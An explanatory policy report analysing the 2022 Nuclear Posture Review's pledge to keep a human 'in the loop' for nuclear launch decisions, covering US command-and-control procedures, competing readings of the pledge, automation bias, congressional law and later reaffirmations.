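# The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review's pledge to keep humans in the loop

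## How a US nuclear launch is decided, and why the pledge was made

A Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) is a Defense Department statement of US nuclear strategy, policy and forces, and each administration usually issues one. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), issued under the Biden administration, promises in one sentence that a human will stay "in the loop" for the actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing comes before the president's decision and executing comes after it, so the promise is hard to judge without knowing what people and machines do at each stage.

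Congress received a classified version of the Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) in March 2022, according to *NNSA to implement key activities supporting President Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), an announcement from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The public version came out on 27 October 2022, in one volume with the National Defense Strategy and the Missile Defense Review. It was the first NPR since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary for legislators, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022).

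*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, sorts the documents that guide nuclear planning into layers. The president issues directives and memoranda, which the defense secretary and then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn into more detailed instructions. The NPR belongs to a last group, "strategy and posture documents", which describe policy. It is neither a statute nor an order to the forces, but it can lead to a presidential directive. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle (*All the King's Weapons*, 2025) that after the 2018 NPR the defense secretary recommended new presidential guidance to match it. In the 2022 NPR, the Department of Defense likewise promised to update the guidance on nuclear "employment", the official term for using the weapons.

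### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, sensors, links and procedures that warns of an attack, supports the president's decision and carries the order to the forces. It has more than 250 components. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's "always/never" requirement that the forces must always be able to launch when the president orders it and must never launch otherwise.

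The Nuclear Posture Review divides nuclear command and control into five functions: detecting and identifying an attack, adapting nuclear plans, holding the conferences in which leaders decide, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces. Planning and force management are continuous, while the other three happen in sequence during a crisis.

The president first approves guidance on what the weapons are supposed to achieve. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, then match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The resulting options go into a "black book" that stays near the president. If none of them fits, STRATCOM can build a new one during the crisis. Knight-Boyle reports that STRATCOM could do this fairly quickly for a handful of weapons, but would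 not have time to plan a strike with hundreds of them against entirely new objectives.

If another country launches ballistic missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of their engines almost at once. The satellites send the data to ground stations, which forward it to North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. This part is automatic. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can then detect the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

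Officers then confirm the event shown on automated displays by voice with the sensor sites. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the checks against false alarms. Human analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must register the same event. Then a conference weighs all the sources together. The early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to tell a real missile from a false alarm, according to a radio report from Ideastream Public Media (2017). In 1979 human error put a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made it display an attack that did not exist. People identified both as false alarms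 before a president faced a decision.

If the warning holds up, more senior people join an emergency conference, until the Pentagon command center asks the White House Military Office to connect the president. In a massive surprise attack, officials would skip most of these steps and bring the president in immediately. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the strike options. Once the president wants to discuss them, the command center opens a separate, formal "nuclear decision conference". Advisers may be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore them. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts his statement in a primer on launch authority, adds that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's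 order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service judges that doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

To give the order, the president uses the "football", a briefcase containing the black book and secure communications equipment. A military aide carries it. A card known as the "biscuit" holds a code that proves the speaker is the president but does not launch weapons. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch and the codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this can take as little as one minute.

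The crews receive the message within seconds. They open a safe and compare the authentication codes in the message with those on a sealed card. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, who in effect vote on the launch. They enter the strike plan's number into their computers to target the missiles.

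Machines already detect the launch, move and display the data, and aim the missiles, while people judge the warning, choose the response and authenticate the order. But software is moving into the human steps as well. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues wrote that in the most rushed case the president would probably be briefed by voice or video link, with poorer visual aids than officials have for a hurricane. The Air Force was already leading work to improve this with a decision-support tool, which is software that gathers, filters or ranks information for the person who decides. The 2022 NPR lists "advanced decision support technology" among the planned NC3 improvements, nine pages after the pledge.

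### The minutes available

Launch under attack means firing missiles after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. This option leaves the least time to decide, and concern about it led Congress to order the 2019 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises. They kept some operational details out of the unclassified version, where they write only that a president would have "a limited number of minutes".

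According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in around 15. In that time, the US would have to detect and assess the attack, confer, decide and launch. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

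The rule about two kinds of sensor could be hard to follow in so little time. If the radars need ten minutes to find a missile, Knight-Boyle suggests, a president who wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed may feel pressed to decide before the radars have confirmed anything. The rule guards well against a faulty satellite reading, but it is weakest in this scenario, where a mistake would matter most.

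Chambers and colleagues rank that scenario as the least likely of the extreme circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons promptly. Submarines on patrol would survive, and bombers could leave their bases given enough warning. Only the missiles in silos could not escape, and an attack on a few of them would leave hundreds intact. The Department of Defense makes a similar argument in the NPR, saying that the country keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can withstand a first strike. The pledge comes immediately afterward, as the last sentence of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorized launches.

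The 2019 study gives only modest support to the argument that time pressure justifies handing more of the sequence to machines. Missile flight time limits how long the president has to decide, so even a perfect detection system would add only seconds or minutes. Chambers and colleagues expected more benefit from preparing the president's advisers, who rarely rehearse the process. They did favor better decision-support tools, because they thought a president who understands the situation sooner has more time to deliberate.

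### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012, the Defense Department adopted a definition of "in the loop" for weapons that select and attack targets, with conventional weapons in mind. A human is in the loop when the system "require[s] human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human *on* the loop can intervene to stop an automated action, but the system can choose or attack a target without that person's input. With the human *out* of the loop, the system is fully automated.

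This needs some adjustment for nuclear weapons, because no single operator picks a target and fires. Planners chose the targets long before, the president picks a plan, and computers aim the missiles. It is more useful to consider each action separately. A human is in the loop for an action if the system cannot take it until a person approves, and on the loop if the system acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. A crew that must match codes before launching is in the loop. If a computer instead sent the launch message after five minutes unless an officer cancelled it, the officer would be on the loop and might have too little time to decide whether to cancel. Automated retaliation of the kind some strategists have proposed could leave no human in the loop.

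Cortino and Murphy report that the US government criticized the phrase "human in the loop" in its submission for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons. The government argued that the phrase obscures what autonomy means, since many weapons already in common use involve minimal human interaction. It had adopted the phrase for nuclear weapons in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

### Where the pledge came from

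The rule behind the pledge dates back to at least 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The modern version, in the Pentagon's handbook, requires the president's "explicit authorization" for any use of nuclear weapons. A machine could not lawfully give the order under this rule, though its wording does not mention machines.

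In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had set up, published its final report. The fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommended that the government state clearly and publicly in the next NPR that only humans, not AI-enabled or autonomous systems, may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended that Washington press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

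Since the policy already existed, the benefit had to come from announcing it. The commission thought that announcing it would give rivals less reason to fear a surprise strike launched with the help of AI, and that they might make equivalent pledges. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that they could still ease a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which both sides would do better by holding back, yet each has reason not to. A country may build an automated launch system if it suspects its rival of building one, and has less incentive to do so if it is confident that the rival is holding back.

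The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's reasoning works if each state would rather hold back as long as the others do, which game theorists call an assurance game. This is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check should change nothing. The preference for holding back is plausible for automated launch, because a system that might start a nuclear war by mistake also endangers its owner. But it is an assumption about what Moscow and Beijing want, and the commission wrote that it was unclear whether they shared American concerns. In a footnote, it conceded that leaders might trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. A political agreement would probably do little about that, though the commission thought that offering one would at least draw attention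 to other states' dangerous behavior.

The commission supported some uses of AI in NC3. In another footnote to the same recommendation, it wrote that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, in order to validate a single sensor's reading and perhaps eliminate false ones. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show why this would be useful. But software used this way would help shape what a president hears, and a pledge that covers only who authorizes a launch would not address that. The NPR's pledge does address it by including the word "informing", and so goes beyond the commission's request.

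There is no direct evidence of who was responsible for the pledge. In the NPR, the Department of Defense names no drafter and does not credit the commission. The National Nuclear Security Administration called itself "a key collaborator" on the review as a whole but did not mention the pledge, and neither did the Congressional Research Service in its summary. The evidence for the commission's influence is circumstantial, since it had asked for a statement in the next NPR and one was included. Allies may also have influenced the decision. Britain published its own pledge in June 2022, and in August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper with wording close to the NPR's to the Review Conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress had received the classified NPR before either of these. If that version already contained the sentence, the joint paper's wording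 may have come from it. Otherwise, the NPR's wording may have come from the joint paper.

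## What the sentence says and what it leaves open

The pledge is a single sentence on page 13 of the NPR. In it, the Department of Defense promises that the United States "will maintain" a human "in the loop" "in all cases" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

The pledge follows a passage on unintended escalation, which can result from an accidental or unauthorized launch. Most of the passage is reassurance that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that the forces are under several layers of control, and that a president would have time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. The lines on launch under attack come just before the pledge.

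The NPR does not mention AI in that paragraph or anywhere else. It comes closest in a few mentions of "emerging technologies", which the Department wants to discuss with China and experiment with in its own nuclear programs. Anyone who cites the sentence as American policy on AI is therefore making an inference, though a fair one, because a promise to keep a person in the loop rules out replacing that person with any kind of machine. But the Department never wrote down what it thought AI could do short of replacing the person, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding that.

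### Phrase by phrase

The lines just before the pledge are about launching under attack and absorbing a first strike, so the natural reading of "in all cases" is that the pledge covers both. It would then hold even when the president has only minutes to decide, which is when an exception would be most tempting.

"Will maintain" implies that humans were already in the loop in October 2022. At that time, satellites detected launches and sent the data onward without anyone approving each transmission. Either automatic detection is not a "critical" action, or it is enough for officers to confirm the result afterward. Either way, the Department was not promising to remove existing automation.

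The Department puts "in the loop" in quotation marks and does not define it. Its definition for conventional weapons, in which an operator selects and authorizes a target, fits a launch crew fairly well but fits "informing" badly, because informing the president involves no target to authorize. The most workable interpretation is that an officer must approve a warning before it goes to the president. One human is enough to meet the wording, and the Department does not specify that person's training, how much time they must have or what evidence they must be able to check.

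The pledge covers "all actions critical to" the President's decisions on nuclear use but does not list them, so whoever decides which actions are critical also decides how far the pledge extends. Suppose software on the ground dismisses a heat source as a wildfire, and no officer ever sees it. If the heat source was in fact a missile, the software took a critical action with no human in the loop.

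The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and assessment. A clue to its purpose appears in the same paragraph, where the Department says its safeguards are meant to prevent "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized" launches. A misinformed launch is one that a president properly orders based on bad information. Requiring a human to authorize the launch would not prevent that, so somebody also has to check the information.

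It is unclear how far back the checking should go. The CIA has used AI to produce its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. A report like that could lead a president to expect an attack well before any satellite detected one. It would then have informed the president's decision, in the ordinary sense of "informed", even though it came from outside the nuclear command system.

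"Executing" covers what happens after the President decides, when the command center encodes the order and crews authenticate it and launch. This is the clearest part of the pledge, because people already carry out these steps under strict procedures.

The case that worries people most is a machine that retaliates by itself after Washington is destroyed. The pledge refers to "decisions by the President", and such a machine would not be executing one, so a very literal reader could argue that the pledge doesn't cover it. That would be a perverse way to read a safety promise, but the sentence alone doesn't rule it out. A separate rule forbids such a machine by requiring the president's explicit authorization.

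The words "initiate and terminate" mean that the pledge also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. A president can recall bombers and hold back weapons that have not yet been launched, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. The order to stop needs the same protection as the order to start, because a fake order could halt a real response, and a machine that missed a genuine order could prolong a war.

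### A narrow and a broad reading

Because of these gaps, the pledge can be read as two quite different promises. Under the narrow reading, a person must take or approve the final step at each stage, but software may prepare everything that person sees. The broad reading adds that a person must be able to examine and reject any machine output that could change what the president hears or what the forces do. The table applies both readings to the five functions of NC3 that the Department lists in the NPR.

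| NC3 function | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying an attack | Software may detect, combine and assess; an officer approves sending the warning on | The officer judges the warning against sensor evidence that the software has not already merged |
| Adapting nuclear plans | Software may draft and rank the options; the president picks one | Planners review the targets, the ranking and the options left out |
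| Holding decision conferences | An officer presents a briefing that software may have written | Officers and advisers check the content of the briefing before relying on it |
| Receiving and executing orders | Crews authenticate the order and launch | People also verify the encoded message and any change of targets |
| Managing and directing the forces | Mostly outside the pledge, until a launch order arrives | Inside the pledge wherever software settles which forces can receive or carry out an order |

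The word "misinformed" favors the broad reading, as does the Department's choice to include "informing" when it could have written only "executing". But "critical" limits the pledge, and "will maintain" suggests that the Department was describing existing practice and had no new inspection regime in mind. The broad reading makes better sense of the sentence as a safeguard, but the narrow one is easier to comply with, and a future official under pressure to field new software could adopt it without contradicting the text.

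The Department plans "advanced decision support technology" for NC3 and also wants better "tactical warning and attack assessment", but it does not connect either with the promise about humans. Software that assesses attacks and supports decisions informs the president, so it matters here which of the two readings applies.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mention that work continues on the cybersecurity of NC3. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted in March 2026 that the military was using the AI company Anthropic's systems in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defense. "Nuclear weapons" could mean anything from warhead maintenance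 to launch planning, so the memo is poor evidence that AI is used in the warning chain.

There are plans to bring it closer. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has announced that it wants software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026).

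### A worked warning

Software in the warning center in Colorado could take in infrared data from satellites and tracks from radars, and report a missile attack with 95 percent confidence. It could also rank three responses for the president. An officer would then read the screen, approve the report and pass it up the chain of command.

This satisfies the narrow reading because the software cannot send the warning until an officer approves it, the president still chooses, and the crews still launch. Whether it satisfies the broad reading depends on what the officer can do before approving the warning.

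In principle, the officer could check quite a lot, though the early-warning team has only three minutes. The officer could telephone the sensor sites and ask what their own equipment shows. Somebody could check that no exercise or test is running, and ask whether an attack makes sense given what is happening in the world. It would be much harder for the officer to find out how the software weighed conflicting signals, what it discarded, or why it left a fourth response off the list.

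The 95 percent figure can also mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that the software never misses an attack, that it gives a false alarm once every ten years, and that a real attack comes once every thousand years. Over a thousand years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so before anyone looks at other evidence, an alarm has roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. If "95 percent" means only that the signals closely resemble a missile attack, an officer who reads it as the chance that an attack is under way would greatly overestimate that chance. In the middle of a war with Russia, an attack would be far more likely to begin with, and the same alarm would be much more credible, but the officer needs to know whether the 95 percent already reflects that.

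Nobody can properly test the figure, either, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Engineers can teach software to recognize a rocket using data from many test flights and space launches, but they have no data from a real attack. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

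Combining the data can also weaken the rule that two different kinds of sensor must register the same event. If satellites and radars each wrongly reported an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But if the software uses the satellite track to decide which faint radar echoes to take seriously, a satellite error can cause a matching radar error. In the worst case, the two errors would always occur together, and the screen would show both sensors agreeing on a false alarm about once every 2.7 years.

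### Whether a human check catches the error

Officers have caught errors of this kind before. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the forerunner of STRATCOM, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and soon many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles had reported nothing. A faulty chip in the equipment that relayed messages from Colorado to the other command posts was putting 2s in place of zeros. People could check the summary on the screen against the sensors, which were working properly.

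On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he later admitted he had not been certain. He explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

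If Petrov had simply passed the warning on, there would still have been a human in the loop in the narrow sense. His presence mattered because he was willing to disbelieve a warning that the system rated as highly reliable.

A few famous cases cannot show how often officers would do the same. Petrov also had reason to distrust his system, which was new. Better software might make such doubt rarer, since an officer who has seen it get a thousand events right has little practice in disagreeing with it. This danger is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

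*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. In it, 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result does not show how a trained warning crew would behave. It does suggest that a short introduction to a new tool may be worse preparation than it looks, which is a concern for a president's advisers, who rarely rehearse.

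Newer research on chatbots supports this. Defense One (2026) summarizes a Wharton business school study, published in January, in which users spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts may stop using the "gut feeling" strategies that help them spot rare exceptions, which are close to how Petrov reasoned. None of this research tested nuclear warning officers, who work in teams under strict procedures, and a procedure that requires a phone call to the radar site applies however the officers feel. The studies are a reason to have such procedures, which the pledge does not require.

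An AI error has also affected preparations for a real military operation. In September 2026, CNN revealed that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Troops were preparing to board and planes were in the air, according to the part of CNN's account reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. One source called it "entirely false" and said it "almost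 started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the remark about a war is one person's opinion. If the account is accurate, humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst put the report together, and other people read it and planned an operation around it. The first check failed, but a late one worked. That is encouraging, but a ship is slow and officials can delay boarding it while they go back to the source, whereas a missile crew's commanders might not get the chance to check again.

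The February 2026 strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed more than 150 people, is weaker evidence. Agahi presents it as a case of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error, not AI.

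### The case for more AI

Human error, which caused the false alarm of 1979, is the best argument for using AI in early warning. People also get tired, and a crisis would give them more data than they could handle.

Agahi describes several ways software could help. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, or monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a fault. Monitoring for faults would address a known problem, since technical failures caused several past false alarms. Catching such failures doesn't always require AI, though. In 1980, simply comparing the outgoing messages with the sensor data would have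 exposed the bad chip.

Raising a detector's threshold to reject more false tracks also rejects more real missiles, unless the software has become better at telling them apart. In the paragraph around the pledge, the Department maintains that US forces can absorb a first strike and still respond. If so, a missed or late warning would be terrible but would leave a president able to act, whereas a false warning that a president believed could start a nuclear war. On its own account of its forces, the Department should therefore prefer software that errs toward rejecting uncertain tracks.

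The argument that AI would give the president more time is weaker. Chambers and colleagues found that faster detection would add little, so most of the gain would have to come from clearer briefings. A president who understood the situation in one minute instead of four would in theory have three more minutes to think. But commanders could just as easily use those minutes to launch sooner, or planners could come to rely on the faster process and cut back the older checks.

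The easiest use to defend is software that gives officers reasons to disbelieve an alarm, while they keep separate access to the satellites and radars. If it wrongly casts doubt on a real attack, the response is delayed and the missiles in their silos may be lost. Software that declares an attack and recommends a response is much more dangerous when it is wrong. Under the narrow reading of the pledge, both are acceptable as long as an officer approves the message.

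## How firmly the pledge binds the United States

A later administration could adopt the narrow reading of the pledge without changing its wording, or drop the pledge altogether. An NPR sets out executive branch policy, so the next president can replace it or stop following it without a vote in Congress. As a strategy document, it also gives no one grounds to sue if the Pentagon breaks the pledge.

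The Biden administration's NPR is still the latest, because the Trump administration has not issued one. Early in 2026 the Defense Department chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The pledge could still have lapsed without anyone withdrawing it, but two later texts, one from Congress and one from the Trump administration, are better evidence that it has survived.

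### What Congress put into law

Congress can bind the Pentagon through its annual spending and authorization laws, which it can use to forbid, require or fund actions, as the National Institute for Public Policy points out in a paper on nuclear forces (NIPP, 2025). Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024.

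The provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. In it, Congress welcomes the "considered use" of AI to secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons in the stockpile work, but says particular care is needed so that these tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

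Congress has stated as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human ..." of the president's decisions on nuclear use.

"Positive human actions" is stricter in one respect than "in the loop", whose meaning is open to dispute. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key, so the phrase plainly excludes an arrangement in which the computer launches unless somebody cancels.

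But Congress left out the word "informing". The language in Section 1638 about validating communications concerns orders sent to the forces, not warnings sent to the president. The section mentions early warning only in its opening part, as an area where AI could help. The software that reports a missile attack with 95 percent confidence would therefore raise no obvious problem under Section 1638, even if the officer could check very little. In its announcement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep control of the final authorization.

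Encode also overstates the measure's effect when it claims that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) similarly described the clause as "requiring positive human action". Congress wrote only that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring such action. Section 1638 gives no official a task, sets no deadline, requires no report and attaches no conditions to funding. If the Pentagon fielded a system that violated the principle, a senator could cite the section at a hearing, but the section creates no duty that could be enforced.

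A president cannot repeal the statutory statement, which gives it one advantage over the NPR. It remains US policy until Congress changes it, and an official who wanted to automate a launch would have to explain to the Pentagon's lawyers why the plan contradicts a statute. A ban on funding any system that can launch without a positive human action would bind the United States much more tightly.

Short of that, lawmakers may oversee commitments that have no legal force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's report on the fiscal year 2027 defense bill directs Pentagon officials to brief Congress on measures to reduce nuclear risks involving Russia and China. The provision is not specifically about human control, but lawmakers could use such a briefing to ask how the Pentagon interprets the pledge.

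### The Trump administration's version

The United States repeated the pledge in its 2026 national report to the Review Conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). As the Arms Control Association quotes the report, the United States will "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The report probably came out a little before May, the month the Association gives. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter post written before the conference, lists the United States among the countries that had not yet reported. The conference opened on 28 April, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In a statement for the United States (2026) on 1 May, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw told delegates that Washington had "recently released" the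 report and had held an event about it the day before, so it must have been out by 30 April.

The obvious difference from 2022 is that the phrase "all actions critical to" is gone. This could widen the promise. Officials could no longer exempt a step by deciding that it is not critical, and even the software that dismisses a heat source as a wildfire would need a human in the loop.

It could also narrow the promise. The 2022 wording requires a human for *each* critical action, while "a human in the loop for informing" the president might require only one person somewhere between the satellites and the Oval Office, such as the officer who reads out the final briefing.

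The drafter probably just shortened the sentence for a diplomatic document. The rest hardly changed, and an official who wanted to weaken the promise would have had more reason to cut "informing", the word that creates most of the obligations. Even so, a future official could exploit the shorter wording.

| Text | Informing the president | Carrying out the decision | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
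| 2022 NPR | Human in the loop for all critical actions | Human in the loop for all critical actions | Any administration |
| Section 1638 | Not covered | AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human actions | Congress |
| 2026 national report | Human in the loop, with no reference to separate actions | Human in the loop, with no reference to separate actions | Any administration |

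The most demanding promise is thus the easiest to withdraw. But the 2026 report shows that the pledge survived a change of party in the White House, and the administration repeated it to foreign governments, which would make dropping it more awkward. That awkwardness binds the United States less firmly than a treaty would, but for now it is the main constraint keeping the country to the "informing" half of the pledge.

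### The nuclear strategy review

The strategy review could still change US nuclear policy. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the STRATCOM commander, previewed it on 5 August 2026 at a conference near Omaha. They want more options for limited nuclear strikes, which probably means more types of tactical weapon, with shorter ranges and smaller yields for battlefield use. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that both men said US declaratory policy would stay the same.

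Declaratory policy is what a government says about when it would use nuclear weapons, and a later Arms Control Association (2026) newsletter describes the officials' remarks as being about those conditions. The remarks are therefore not an assurance about the pledge. The reported changes concern targets and types of weapon, and none of them affects the human in the loop. According to Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, the plans were still described as "reported" in late November, when two Democratic senators urged the defense secretary to abandon them.

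The review could strain the pledge further without mentioning it. A limited strike in a regional war would depend on fresh intelligence about where enemy forces are and what they are about to do, and militaries already use AI to help produce such intelligence. If presidents have more such options, more of the information behind a nuclear decision will come from ordinary battlefield software outside NC3, where it is least clear that the pledge applies.

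*Chapter 24* of Title 10 of the US Code requires the president to report to Congress at least 60 days before putting a changed nuclear employment strategy into effect. Unlike Section 1638, this is a real duty with a deadline. But it applies to changes in the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon could reasonably argue that new software in a warning center is none of these. The Arms Control Association also expects that any description of the changes may be muted.

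### Checking from the inside

Outsiders cannot inspect NC3, so only people with clearances can properly test whether the United States is keeping the pledge. Congress ordered an independent review of the safety of nuclear weapons and NC3 for fiscal year 2022. That fiscal year ended four weeks before the Pentagon published the pledge, so the order could hardly have required reviewers to check compliance with it. The order also came before the boom in chatbots and AI agents.

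The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new round of fail-safe reviews. In the group's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams defines these as thorough, periodic, independent checks of how well nuclear weapons and the systems around them are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Older reviews could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that engineers can test it adequately, and that human judgment is central to decisions. Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also finds it unclear what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has sped events up so much that people need it to keep pace.

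The idea has other supporters. In their July 2026 Rome Declaration, Nobel laureates and policy experts convened by the Vatican called for fail-safe reviews and a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear operations. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, lists hazards including automation bias, fabricated output from AI models and exploitable software flaws.

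A review would reveal more under the broad reading of the pledge than under the narrow one. The narrow reading would require reviewers only to find an officer's approval next to every warning and order. To test the broad reading, they could plant false warnings in exercises and count how many the officers catch, check whether officers can still look at the satellite and radar data separately, or ask how often anyone overrules the software. If nobody ever does, either the software is very accurate or nobody is really checking it, and the planted warnings would help to show which.

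Most of the results would have to stay secret. They could reassure Congress, but they would do little to convince Moscow or Beijing.

### The argument for letting a machine retaliate

Some strategists think the United States would be safer without a human in the loop if an enemy believed that a surprise attack on Washington would kill everyone who can order a response. US submarines would survive, but the enemy might hope that they would never receive an order. If a machine would retaliate anyway, killing the leadership would be pointless, and the enemy would have less reason to attack.

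The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. The system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). If it detected an attack and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official operating the system. Perimeter was only partly automated, because a person still had to use that authority.

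In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. A system that launched without the president's order would break the rule requiring explicit presidential authorization. It would not necessarily break the pledge or Section 1638, because both cover only the president's own decisions.

Automation might also make threats more believable. Threats against another nuclear power are usually hard to make credible, because the other side knows that carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A machine that will act regardless removes the doubt about whether a leader would follow through.

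Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries such as Britain with a nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

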